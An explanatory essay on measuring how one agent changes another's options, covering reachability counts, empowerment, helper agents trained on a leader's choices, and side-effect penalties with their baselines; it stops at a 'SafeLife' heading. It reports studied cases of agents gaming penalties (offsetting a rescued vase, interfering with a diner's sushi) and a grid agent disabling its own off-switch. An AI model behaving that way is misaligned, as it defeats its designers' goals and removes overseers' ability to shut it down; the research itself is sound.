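# Why one agent's effect on another agent's options is hard to calculate

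## What it means to change another agent's options, and an exact calculation in a small world

In artificial intelligence research, an agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a robot, a video game character or a piece of software. Its options are the futures it could bring about from its current situation. When two agents share a world, the actions of one can increase or reduce the other's options. For example, locking a shared office takes some options away from a colleague, and giving the colleague a spare key restores some of them.

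Researchers have wanted to measure this effect for different reasons. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to penalise an artificial agent for disrupting its surroundings more than its task required. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, wanted to know when an assistant that serves one person reduces a bystander's control. Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) report in *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* that a computer-controlled video game companion that acts to keep the player's options open will shoot enemies who threaten the player, even though no rule requires it to.

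The simplest candidate measure of an agent's options is the number of moves open to it. Othello players call this "mobility", and Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, cite its discovery as a breakthrough in the strategy of the game. It makes more sense to count results than moves because, as they also explain, different moves can have the same result, and the same move can have different results on different occasions.

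### A corridor with a door

Agent A can affect the options of agent B. B stands in cell 1 of a corridor of seven cells. At each step, B can move one cell left or right, or stay. Cell 4 contains a door that starts shut, and only A can control it. How much does A change B's options by opening the door?

A state is a complete description of the modelled world at one moment. In the corridor, it consists of B's cell and the position of the door. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state, such as "always step right" or "pick a move at random". States, actions and the probabilities of passing from one state to the next make up a Markov decision process, provided that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. This condition, called the Markov property, is why the state includes the door. If the state held only B's cell,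 knowing that B was in cell 3 would not be enough to tell whether a step to the right would succeed. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) point out in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* that the Markov property belongs to the model, not to the world. If some of the past still matters, a modeller can include it in the state, but this increases the number of states.

Most such models also have rewards. The corridor has none, and *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) likewise begins from a "rewardless" process, because what an agent could do is separate from what it wants.

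Boutilier and colleagues treat other agents' actions as exogenous events, which are events outside the decision-maker's control, and include their effects in the transition probabilities. For B, A's actions are such events. A step right from cell 3 leaves B in cell 3 if the door is shut and takes B to cell 4 if it is open. A has changed what one of B's moves does without touching B or removing any of B's moves.

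The horizon is the number of future steps that the calculation covers, and the reachable set is the set of states that B can bring about within that many steps. Because A sets the door's position before B starts moving, we can count the states in this set by counting the cells B can reach.

| Steps ahead | Cells B can reach, door shut | Cells B can reach, door open | A's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
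| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

The "door shut" column is the baseline, the state or policy with which the result of A's action is compared. It describes a counterfactual, what would have happened had A acted otherwise. Subtracting it gives A's effect, which is 0, 1 or 4 cells depending on the horizon. All three answers are correct, because B cannot get near the door within one step but can walk the whole corridor within six.

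One way to soften the cut-off is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of each later step. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of one state from another as the expected value of γ^N under the best policy, where γ is the discount factor and N is the number of steps needed to get there. At γ = 0.9, cell 4 has a reachability of 0.9³, or 0.73, and cell 7 has 0.53. The reachabilities of all the cells add up to 2.71 with the door shut and 5.22 with it open, so opening the door is worth about two and a half cells. At γ = 0.5 it is worth less than a quarter of a cell. The result still depends on an arbitrary choice, now of γ rather than the horizon.

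### What the count needed

The arithmetic was trivial because the example supplied five things:

1. A correct model. If the hinge has rusted solid and nobody has told the modeller, the table still shows an effect of 4 and the true effect is 0.
2. A finite list of states. The list is also a choice. A modeller who describes the corridor as two places, "before the door" and "from the door on", gets an effect of 1 at six steps for the same door and the same B.
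3. A fixed horizon (or, with discounting, a fixed γ).
4. An assumption about B's behaviour. The table credits B with every sequence of moves that the corridor allows. A B who never leaves cell 1, or who does not know that the door is open, gains nothing in practice.
5. A baseline for A. Leaving the door shut is the obvious one, but Yang and colleagues also allow a reference policy that picks actions at random. If the reference A opens the door half the time, B can reach five cells on average within six steps. Opening the door then counts as +2, and leaving it alone, which had an effect of zero by definition a moment ago, counts as −2.

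Each of the eight cases below lacks at least one of these. The count also gave every cell the same weight, although B may care only about cell 7.

### From counting to bits

The corridor example also left out chance. Suppose B's steps fail one time in ten, as they do for the office robot in Boutilier and colleagues' running example. B can still reach cell 2 from cell 1 in one step, so the count of reachable cells stays at two, but B has less control over where it ends up. Empowerment is a measure that reflects this loss of control.

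Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment using communication theory. They treat the agent's sequence of n actions as a transmitted signal and its sensor reading n steps later as the received signal. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel between them, which is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the actions can carry to that reading. It is zero when the agent has no control over what it senses. The agent has "free will" in the limited sense that it may perform any sequence of n actions.

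Write X for B's sequence of actions and Y for the state that follows. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. The information that X carries about Y is the difference:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Empowerment is the largest value this difference can take across all the probability distributions B might use to pick X.

In a deterministic world each sequence of actions leads to exactly one state, so H(Y|X) is zero and only H(Y) remains. Entropy is largest when all the possible outcomes are equally likely. B can make them equally likely by picking one sequence of moves for each reachable cell and choosing among those sequences uniformly at random. The entropy of k equally likely outcomes is log₂ k, so empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of reachable states. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give this derivation in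 a survey also called *Empowerment*. With a horizon of six, B's empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits with the door shut and log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits with it open. The number of six-move sequences, which is 729 in both cases, does not affect the result.

The two measures differ when steps are unreliable. If moves always succeed, B has log₂ 2 = 1 bit one step ahead. If the step right fails one time in ten, the channel capacity falls to 0.76 bits, while the count of reachable cells remains 2. For larger noisy worlds, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard iterative procedure, finds the capacity, but it requires the probability of every outcome for every sequence of actions.

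The original definition of empowerment concerns what the agent senses, which is the full state only if its sensors are good enough. Salge, Glackin and Polani describe an agent in a grid that can push a box but cannot perceive it. Its empowerment is the same as if the box did not exist. Under this definition, A could lower B's empowerment by switching off the lights.

The result also depends on the horizon, which is the number of steps ahead the calculation looks. For a ten-by-ten maze and a horizon of five steps, Salge, Glackin and Polani report values from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which correspond to 11 and 46 reachable squares, with the highest values in the central squares. At a hundred steps, the agent can reach every square from every other, so all squares have the same value. A long horizon can therefore give the same value to standing next to the door and standing at the far end, while a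 horizon too short to reach the door leaves it out of the calculation.

Empowerment assumes the best possible use of B's actions, whereas effective empowerment measures the information that B's actions carry about later states under the policy B is assumed to follow. Yang and colleagues define effective empowerment as the mutual information I(X;Y) between B's next H actions, X, and the state after them, Y, with everyone's policies held fixed. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) call the original quantity "potential" empowerment and define it as the maximum of effective empowerment. They credit the distinction to earlier work by Capdepuy. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes empowerment as a property of the state, the dynamics and the available actions, and the figure for any actual policy as a lower bound on it.

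Effective and potential empowerment can differ widely in the corridor. Suppose B wanders, choosing left, right or stay with equal probability at each step, and stays in place if it steps into a wall or a shut door. After six steps, B's effective empowerment is 1.58 bits with the door shut and 2.09 with it open. Opening the door therefore adds 0.51 bits, compared with 1.22 bits of potential empowerment, because wandering rarely gets B far past the door. If B instead moves right at every step, the door determines whether B ends in cell 3 or cell 7. That is surely a large effect on B, yet B's effective empowerment is zero in both cases, because its actions never vary and so carry no information.

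That is a strange result for a measure of influence, but there is a practical reason to accept it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, a 2024 paper on training assistants, adopts effective empowerment because researchers can sample how people currently behave but can't sample from arbitrary, more capable policies. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) also treats it as the tractable alternative to the original definition.

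### Twenty light switches

The remaining obstacle is computing time, because the number of states grows quickly. If the corridor also had twenty light switches, each independently on or off, the seven states with the door open would become 7 × 2²⁰, or 7,340,032. Each additional switch would double that number. The office robot example from Boutilier and colleagues shows the same growth on a smaller scale. The robot's location and the presence of mail make 10 states, and adding the tidiness of the lab and three more yes-or-no facts brings the total to 400.

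The standard methods for solving Markov decision processes take time polynomial in the number of states. As *Factored Value Iteration Converges* (2008) notes, a problem with m variables of n values each has n^m states, so the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. In the seven-cell corridor, a full table for one action, with a row and a column for every state, has 49 entries. With the switches, it has about 54 trillion, nearly all of them zero.

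The number of action sequences also grows exponentially with the horizon. Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues describe earlier work in which an agent with twelve actions had to plan fifteen steps ahead. That makes about 15 quadrillion sequences, so the experimenters evaluated a random sample. The agent then overlooked places it could reach only through a few specific first moves, such as those needed to cross a bridge. Sampling can miss places behind a door for the same reason. Even in the plain corridor, only one of the 729 six-step sequences ends in cell 7, and a random sample of a hundred would miss it about 87% of the time. Better search helps, but reachability in some puzzles has been proven hard to compute by any method, and a world with continuous positions has infinitely many states.

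The switches change the answer as well as the work of calculating it. If B can flip any one switch per step instead of moving, then within six steps it can bring about 88,356 states with the door shut and 89,940 with it open. A's effect rises from 4 states to 1,584, but as a share of B's options it falls from more than half to under 2 per cent, or from 1.22 bits to 0.03. Over 26 steps, which is enough to walk the corridor and flip every switch, the effect is 4,194,304 states, or 1.22 bits again.

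## A helper that opens a door: counting the states another agent can reach

In the corridor example, we simply had A open the door. Building an agent that works out for itself that the door is worth opening, without knowing where B wants to go, is harder. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques attempted this in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2022). Their helper (our A) shares a world with a "leader" (our B), whose goal the helper cannot see. The helper learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and shifting towards those that bring more reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues reward it for the number of states the leader can reach, or an estimate of that number, whereas a designer would normally reward it for the leader's success.

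They use the number of reachable states as a proxy for people's goals because those goals are hard to state in full and may be ambiguous or even contradictory. More choice should help with most goals, an intuition that Turner and colleagues formalized as a theorem. In practice, quantities that are easier to compute replace the count.

### From a count to the entropy of one move

The most direct estimator is discrete choice, which is the number of states that the leader has some chance of occupying n steps from now:

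DCₙ(sₜ) = |{s : P(sₜ₊ₙ = s | sₜ) > 0}|

Here sₜ is the present state and the vertical bars give the size of the set. For B in cell 1 of the corridor and a horizon of six, discrete choice is 3 with the door shut and 7 with it open, as before. Discrete choice ignores how likely each state is. If the door is open and B moves at random, it has one chance in 729 of being in cell 7 after six steps and about one in three of being in cell 1, yet each cell adds 1 to the count. The count can't be used in very large or continuous worlds.

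Entropic choice replaces the count with the uncertainty about where the leader will be:

ECₙ(sₜ) = H(sₜ₊ₙ | sₜ) = −Σ P(s | sₜ) log P(s | sₜ)

where P(s | sₜ) is the probability that the leader is in state s after n steps. Because entropy never exceeds the logarithm of the number of outcomes, entropic choice is never more than log DCₙ, and a program can estimate it from sampled runs. For the wandering B it is 2.09 bits with the door open, against 2.81 for the logarithm of the count. The gap arises because B is still in one of the first three cells 85% of the time.

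Like effective empowerment, entropic choice depends on what the leader tends to do rather than on everything it can do, so it is zero for a leader that always steps right. It also does not depend on the source of the uncertainty. Suppose the corridor had a mechanism that, after six steps, threw B into one of the seven cells at random. B's discrete choice would be 7 and its entropic choice 2.81 bits, the highest possible values, but its empowerment would be zero because nothing B did would affect where it ended up. This is the main objection to measures built on states alone. Yang and colleagues describe the leader's choice as simpler to compute because it leaves out the leader's actions, but they prefer empowerment because a state can remain accessible to someone entirely through the efforts of others.

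One of those others is the helper, and a helper paid for uncertainty has an easy way to produce it. Let B always step right, and let A toss a coin to decide whether to open the door. B ends in cell 3 or cell 7 with equal probability, so the entropy is 1 bit, all of it from A's coin. The state also includes the helper's own position, so a helper that ran about at random would collect reward even if the leader were locked in a cupboard. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore condition on the helper's actions over the same n steps, written a here:

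ECₙ(sₜ) = H(sₜ₊ₙ | a, sₜ) = H(sₜ₊ₙ, a | sₜ) − H(a | sₜ)

The right-hand side is the joint uncertainty about the future state and the helper's actions, minus the uncertainty about the helper's actions. In the coin example both terms are 1 bit, so the difference is correctly zero. The correction does not remove the randomness of the mechanism that throws B around, because that randomness comes from neither agent.

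Immediate choice is much cheaper still. It sets the horizon to one step and assumes that each of the leader's actions leads to a different state. The uncertainty about the next state is then the same as the uncertainty about the next action, which the leader's policy π gives directly:

IC(sₜ) = H(π(a | sₜ))

In this formula, a is the leader's action. The calculation no longer requires predicting what the action will lead to, but it also leaves out anything more than one step away, such as a door three cells off. The assumption can fail even for one step, because in cell 1 of the corridor "left" and "stay" both leave B where it is. A wandering B there has an immediate choice of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, but the entropy of its next cell is only 0.92 bits.

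### The door and the dead end

Franzmeyer and colleagues first tested the idea on small grids, where they could look ahead several steps. They varied two settings that are easy to confuse. The horizon n (1, 3 or 12) sets how many steps ahead they looked for states the leader might reach. The helper's discount factor (0.1 or 0.7) sets how heavily the helper weights later rewards.

In the door scenario, the helper learned to open the door only with the longer horizons and the higher discount factor. The horizon matters for the same reason as in the corridor. The discount factor matters because the estimate assumes, for simplicity, that the helper holds still while the leader moves. A door that the helper could open in a few steps therefore counts as shut until the helper has opened it, so the reward comes late. If opening the door adds four states and takes five steps, the discounted gain is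 4 × 0.7⁵ = 0.67 of a state at the higher discount factor and 0.00004 at the lower one, which is so small that almost any difference in immediate reward outweighs it.

The dead-end scenario is more worrying because a short-sighted helper does harm by blocking the leader's way to its goal, which lies in a dead end. In a made-up floor plan, a room of five squares by five has a dead-end passage three squares long leading off the middle of one wall. The leader can step in four directions or stay, so in one step it can reach 5 squares from the middle of the room but only 2 from the end of the passage. A helper that looks one step ahead therefore gets a higher count by standing in the mouth of the passage and keeping the leader in the room. With a horizon of 12 steps, the leader can reach all 28 squares even from the end of the passage. Going in no longer lowers the count, but blocking the passage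 puts three squares out of reach, so a helper with this longer horizon has a reason to step aside.

A longer horizon solves the problem here, but only because the leader can walk back out. If the door to the goal locked behind the leader, the leader could reach fewer states from inside than from outside, however long the horizon, and a helper that maximised the count would never let it reach its goal. A very long horizon can also give every position the same value, as it did in the maze of Salge, Glackin and Polani.

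### The variance of random futures

The idea of helping someone by increasing their control was about five years old by then. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton had applied it to computer-controlled game companions in 2016. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for "Assistance via Empowerment", had trained assistants on a reward with two parts:

R = R_original + c × E_human

R_original covers anything unrelated to the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. E_human is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, and the coefficient c sets its weight.

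Du and colleagues started with a grid where heavy blocks hem in a simulated human, who heads straight for a goal. The assistant can move the blocks but cannot see the goal. The grid was small enough to estimate empowerment by sampling 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states, which is close to the logarithm of discrete choice. They also tried a cruder substitute, the variance of the end states, and compared both with assistants that guessed the goal from the human's movements. Each figure comes from 100 trials, and the step counts exclude failed trials.

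| Assistant | Human trapped in a corner: success (mean steps) | Human trapped in the centre: success (mean steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.10) | 100% (1.91) |
| Guesses between two goals, the true one included | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Guesses between two goals, the true one missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Guesses among all squares | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises the log of the count | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |
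| Maximises the variance | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |

When a guessing assistant was unsure where the human was going, it sometimes put a block on the goal. The human then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, and the two stood there until the trial timed out at 1,000 steps. An assistant that maximises the count would move the block, because the block takes a square away from the human. But this assistant is slower. When the human was trapped in the centre, it took nearly twice as many steps as an assistant that chose correctly between two goals.

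Du and colleagues wanted an assistant that could learn while a person played, and they judged existing methods of estimating empowerment too slow. Their faster substitute starts a few random simulated runs from the current state and measures the variance of the end states. This requires a simulator that can start from any state, which is easy to arrange in a video game and much harder in a kitchen.

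Variance measures how spread out B's possible positions are, not how many there are. If B is equally likely to end in any of the corridor's seven cells, the variance of its position is 4. If B can reach only the two end cells, with equal probability, the variance is 9. An assistant that maximised variance would therefore cut B off from the five middle cells. Du and colleagues call the measure a coarse proxy that assumes the same noise everywhere, and they attribute the occasional blocked goal on the grid to its inaccuracy.

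They then tried it with people. In the video game Lunar Lander, the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. An artificial copilot received the player's inputs but not the location of the landing site, and could override the controls. Its reward included the variance of the lander's final position over ten random runs. Twenty people played 50 rounds with this copilot and 50 with one that lacked the variance term, without being told how the two differed. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the variance term and 17% without it.

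That is a real improvement, and the participants also found that the copilot made parts of the task easier. It is less certain that it gave them more control. They rated their control at 4.7 out of 7, against 3.6 for the other copilot, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. The variance couldn't have shown whether they had more control either, because the player and copilot steer the same lander and it measures what they could do together, without separating the player's share.

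A lander on the ground also has very few possible futures, so when c was too high the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Du and colleagues used 0.001, the best of the values they had tried with simulated pilots. The right weight on the player's options was evidently small, and they could find it only because they knew what the player was trying to do.

### One step ahead in foraging and tag

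In their larger experiments, a foraging game and a game of tag, Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice, taken directly from the leader's policy, instead of looking ahead. Estimating entropic choice over many steps would have taken too much computing time. On a small grid, a program can carry the leader's probabilities forward square by square, but the state in the foraging game includes both agents and every uncollected apple, and tag has several moving players.

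In the foraging game, two agents have to stand beside an apple at the same time to collect it, so the leader needs the helper. In tag, pursuers chase the leader and the helper can block them. Franzmeyer and colleagues report that across their environments the helpers performed comparably to agents explicitly trained to cooperate, and in some cases outperformed them. This is impressive because the helpers' reward was not defined in terms of apples or being caught.

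It is less clear why it worked. One likely reason is that a helper trained on immediate choice maximises the discounted sum of the leader's immediate choice over all later steps, so it can act now to give the leader more freedom in ten steps' time. Another is that, in tag, freedom in the next move probably goes along with freedom later on. A leader with pursuers on three sides has one sensible move, and a trained policy will pick it nearly every time, which gives an entropy close to zero. A leader in the open with four equally good directions has an entropy of 2 bits.

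The connection is easy to break. With a horizon of one, the helper in the grid experiments left the door shut, because the door made too little difference to the leader's next move. Another problem is that immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's policy, so it is near zero for a leader that sees an apple and runs straight for it, even if the leader could have gone to many other places. It is high for a leader that has no idea what to do, so a helper could in principle raise its reward by keeping the leader undecided, for instance by hiding the apple.

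Apples collected and captures avoided measure how well the leader did at its task, so they are good evidence that the reward trained a useful helper in these two games. They are weak evidence that the helper gave the leader more options, counted as the states it could reach twelve steps later, because a leader can do better at its task while that number falls. This happens when the leader walks into the dead end where its goal is. Using immediate choice as a measurement would require comparing it with the full count in worlds small enough to allow both, and in the door scenario the two give conflicting results.

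Calculating immediate choice also requires access to the leader's policy. Franzmeyer and colleagues could read off their leaders' action probabilities because the leaders were programs. With a person, an observer would have to estimate the probabilities from behaviour, and a person may never be in exactly the same situation twice.

### What later work kept

Researchers have kept the central idea of training a helper on what the other agent could do instead of on a guess at what it wants, but they have largely replaced the ways of estimating what it could do. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* retested Du and colleagues' variance method on the grid with the heavy blocks and added more blocks. With the original two blocks, the variance method learned faster than a newer estimator, which learns effective empowerment from experience, and did as well. In harder versions, with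 up to ten blocks, the variance method did worse than a helper that moved at random.

The same paper tried both methods in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In a cramped kitchen, the variance method scored 5 points, random movement 69 and the newer estimator 91. The variance method did so much worse than random movement because it was getting in the cook's way. The cooks were simulated, so the newer estimator still lacks a test with real players like the one Du and colleagues ran.

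The newer estimator and the method of Yang and colleagues also include the leader's actions in the calculation again. Both compare what happens after one action with what happens on average, so a mechanism that moves B at random no longer raises the estimate of B's options. The drawback is that the helper must observe those actions, whereas entropic choice needs only the states that follow.

Other researchers went back to guessing goals. *NOPA* (2023) tested household helpers in a simulated home and found that an empowerment-based helper sped up the work very little. It concluded that a helper has to infer the goal as it goes along. *NOPA*'s own helper does nothing until it is confident, and returns objects that turn out not to be needed. The different settings explain some of the disagreement with Du and colleagues. Their simulated human was walled in, so almost any increase in reachable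 squares was progress. A person laying a table at home can already reach the plates and cutlery but is short of time. Adding to the count of reachable states does little for them, and even a helper that knew the goal from the start achieved a speedup of only 1.29.

All of these helpers had an easier job than measuring A's effect on B. To choose well, a helper only has to rank its own actions, and the ranking stays the same if its estimates are too high by the same amount for every action. Measuring the size of the effect requires a comparison with what B could have reached if A had done something else, and the reward in these experiments doesn't specify that alternative.

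## A vase and a sushi belt: comparing with what would otherwise have happened

A count of B's options describes B's situation at one moment, but not how much of that situation A caused. Suppose B stands in cell 1 of the corridor and can reach all seven cells within six steps. The door was already open when A arrived this morning, but a spring would have pulled it shut a minute later. A wedged it open and has just switched on a lamp. The number of cells A added depends on what we compare the present with. Compared with the moment A arrived, A added none, because B could reach seven cells then too. Compared with a morning on which A did nothing at all, A added four, because the spring would have left B with three. Compared with A doing nothing instead of switching on the lamp, A added none, because the wedge was already in place.

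Krakovna and colleagues call these three baselines the starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction. They penalise side effects, or needless disruptions, by giving the agent at each step

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁ ; s′ₜ₊₁)

where r is the reward for the task, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They varied the baseline and the deviation measure separately, in small grid worlds that each bring out one kind of bad behaviour. This is a good way to test a baseline, because an agent that trains on a faulty comparison will learn to exploit the fault.

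### The diner's sushi and the rescued vase

One of the grid worlds is a restaurant where a conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions. A hungry diner eats the sushi when it reaches the end. The agent earns its reward by reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt on the way. An agent with no penalty usually leaves the dish alone. An agent penalized for the loss of reachable states since the start knocks the sushi off the belt before the diner can eat it. Once the diner eats the sushi, states with sushi in them can no longer be reached, and the penalty counts that loss against the agent. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference.

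The inaction baseline removes the incentive to stop the diner from eating, because it compares the present with the state the world would have reached if the agent had never acted, and the diner eats in that world too. But it creates a different problem, called offsetting. In another grid world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The agent takes the vase off, collects the points and puts the vase back on the belt. It does this because the vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and is penalized on every remaining step. If the penalty were 1 point a step and fifteen steps remained, the agent would lose 15 points by leaving the vase on the floor, and could avoid most of that loss by letting it break.

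*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced stepwise inaction to prevent the agent from putting the vase back on the belt after rescuing it. This baseline branches off from the previous state, so it compares each action with doing nothing on that one step. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase. On the next step, the vase stays safe if the agent does nothing, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

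Comparing only one step ahead misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later whether or not the agent acted, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. The remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what follows if the agent stays idle from now on. One rollout starts from the state after the action and another from the baseline state, and the vase breaks only in the first. Turner and colleagues ran theirs to the ninth time step. Krakovna and colleagues compare the two rollouts at every later step, giving less weight to later steps. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of this research, lists how long to run the rollouts as an unsolved problem, because rollouts of a fixed length miss any effects that come later.

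Even a long rollout can leave the agent with the wrong incentive. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to leave a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent is penalized as soon as it opens the door, because the rollout from that point includes the broken vase. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Shutting it takes an extra step, so the agent walks away. Under the older inaction baseline, the comparison is still with an intact vase, so the agent goes back to shut the door.

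For this reason Krakovna and colleagues recommended returning to the older baseline, although their own earlier paper had favoured stepwise inaction. Shutting the door is a form of offsetting, since the agent undoes its own action, but it is a form we want. They propose using the task reward to separate good offsetting from bad. If the agent earns points in every state where the vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue, it no longer benefits from putting the vase back on the belt. This seems reasonable for a vase, but the designer then has to do some of the work that the penalty was meant to save. Naiff and Goel favour a compromise in which the agent plans several steps at a time and compares the plan with inaction over the same steps. The agent would then tidy up after itself without trying to reverse changes from long ago, which other people may have come to rely on.

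All of this assumes that "doing nothing" is well defined and harmless. Krakovna and colleagues point out that for a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash. The crash would have spilled any coffee in the car, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling it. Following the road would be a better default, but it has no obvious equivalent in other tasks. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's related 2021 proposal, in which the baseline is the performance of an agent that hands every decision to a human. This baseline would work for the car if someone else in it can drive.

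Recent work has mostly kept the comparison with inaction. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise version because it penalizes each action only once and doesn't penalize inaction. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar test to software agents that make payments, write to databases and send emails. An action has a side effect if it changes the chances of what happens next to the bank ledger or the database, compared with a null action, and the agent cannot freely undo the change by itself. The null action is at least clear for an email, where the agent doesn't send it.

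### One vase or a hundred

With a baseline in place, the calculation still needs a deviation measure. The simplest candidate uses reachability, the expected value of γ^N under the best policy:

R(x; y) = max over policies π of E[γ^N]

Here N is the number of steps from x to y. Unreachability is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state from the current one:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ)

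Unreachability hits its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change, however small. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a grid world where a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The quickest path pushes the box down into a corner, where it is stuck for good. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right. The agent can push it back from there, but then ends up on the other side of the box, so the exact starting arrangement can't be restored. Both paths have an unreachability of 1 and so get the same penalty. The agent therefore takes the quickest path and leaves the box stuck in the corner, whichever of the three baselines is used.

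Relative reachability compares the two situations state by state:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

The sum covers every state s in the model, and |S| is the number of states. The formula calculates how much harder each state is to reach from the current state than from the baseline, counts any improvement as zero, and averages the results. Pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable. Pushing it to the right makes far fewer states unreachable, so the penalty is smaller and the agent takes the longer route.

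The formula does less well at grading large losses. Krakovna and colleagues consider a world with two vases, each either whole or broken, which makes four states. All four are reachable while both vases are whole, but only two are after one breaks, so the undiscounted penalty is 1/2. With more vases, each breakage still halves the number of reachable states, so breaking k of them gives a penalty of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. The penalty is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and almost exactly 1 for a hundred. After ten have been broken, breaking an eleventh adds only about 0.0005. Relative reachability therefore penalizes breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, which unreachability cannot do, but only about twice as much.

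A third measure, attainable utility, replaces the list of states with a list of possible goals and counts changes in how well the agent could achieve each. The table gives the results for the discounted versions of all three measures. A pass means the agent left the sushi alone, kept the vase off the belt or kept the box out of the corner.

| Test | Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
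|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Sushi | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Vase | Unreachability | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Vase | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Box | Unreachability | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Box | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Two of these results need qualifying. With the starting state as the baseline, unreachability passes the sushi test only because the belt moves whatever the agent does. The starting state is therefore always unreachable and the penalty is always 1, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. In the vase test with the inaction baseline, agents using one version of attainable utility avoided offsetting some of the time, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to incomplete training. Agents using undiscounted relative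 reachability always avoided it. They can always put the vase back, so taking it off the belt makes no state unreachable and there is no penalty to offset.

These worlds have to be tiny because relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states. The corridor with twenty light switches and an open door has 7,340,032 states, so it needs about 54 trillion values. Unlike the table of transitions, this table has no zeros for a program to leave out, because the agent can get from any arrangement of the switches to any other, given enough time. At four bytes per value, the table would take up about 215 terabytes. The stepwise baseline also requires a rollout from each of the two branches for every action the agent considers. If each rollout has nine steps and nothing happens by chance, the program has to look up 132 million reachabilities for a single action. If chance plays a part,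 each rollout becomes a branching tree. Krakovna and colleagues also gave their agents a perfect simulator of what happens when the agent does nothing, and no such simulator exists for a real environment such as an office.

### A few random goals in place of every state

The method of Turner and colleagues, attainable utility preservation, avoids the table of pairs. The designer picks a few auxiliary reward functions, which stand for goals the agent might have had. For each of them the agent learns a value Q(s, a), the discounted reward it could expect if it took action a in state s and then did its best for that goal. The penalty for an action is

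Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where the sum runs over the auxiliary goals and ∅ means doing nothing. A scaling factor then makes penalties comparable between situations. If each auxiliary goal were "reach this one state" and the list covered every state, the measure would be close to relative reachability.

The method needed surprisingly few goals, and they had little to do with what people care about. Turner and colleagues created each goal by giving every state a random reward, and in the world with the box, about five such goals were enough to keep the box out of the corner. Their explanation is that different goals tend to become easier or harder to achieve together. An agent whose box is jammed or gone is less able to achieve most goals.

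Turner and colleagues' penalty, attainable utility preservation, counts gains as well as losses, partly to discourage an agent from disabling its own off-switch. An agent that disables the switch can achieve more than one that lets people turn it off, so a penalty on losses alone does not discourage this. In a grid world that tests for it, the agent disabled the switch under the original form of relative reachability but not under attainable utility preservation. Attainable utility preservation passed all five of their tests, but this seems to be because of its stepwise baseline and its counting of gains. They expected relative reachability to pass too with those two changes.

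The off-switch example also shows how much the penalty depends on the rollouts. The agent has two steps in which to disable the switch, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on. Doing nothing on the first step barely hurts that goal, because the agent can still disable the switch on the second. A one-step comparison therefore gives a penalty of 1, whereas comparing with an actual shutdown gives 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the example's discount factor of γ = 0.996.

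A measure that counts gains and losses alike can show that A has changed something for someone else, but not whether A has helped. For example, opening a door and shutting it give the same number.

### SafeLife

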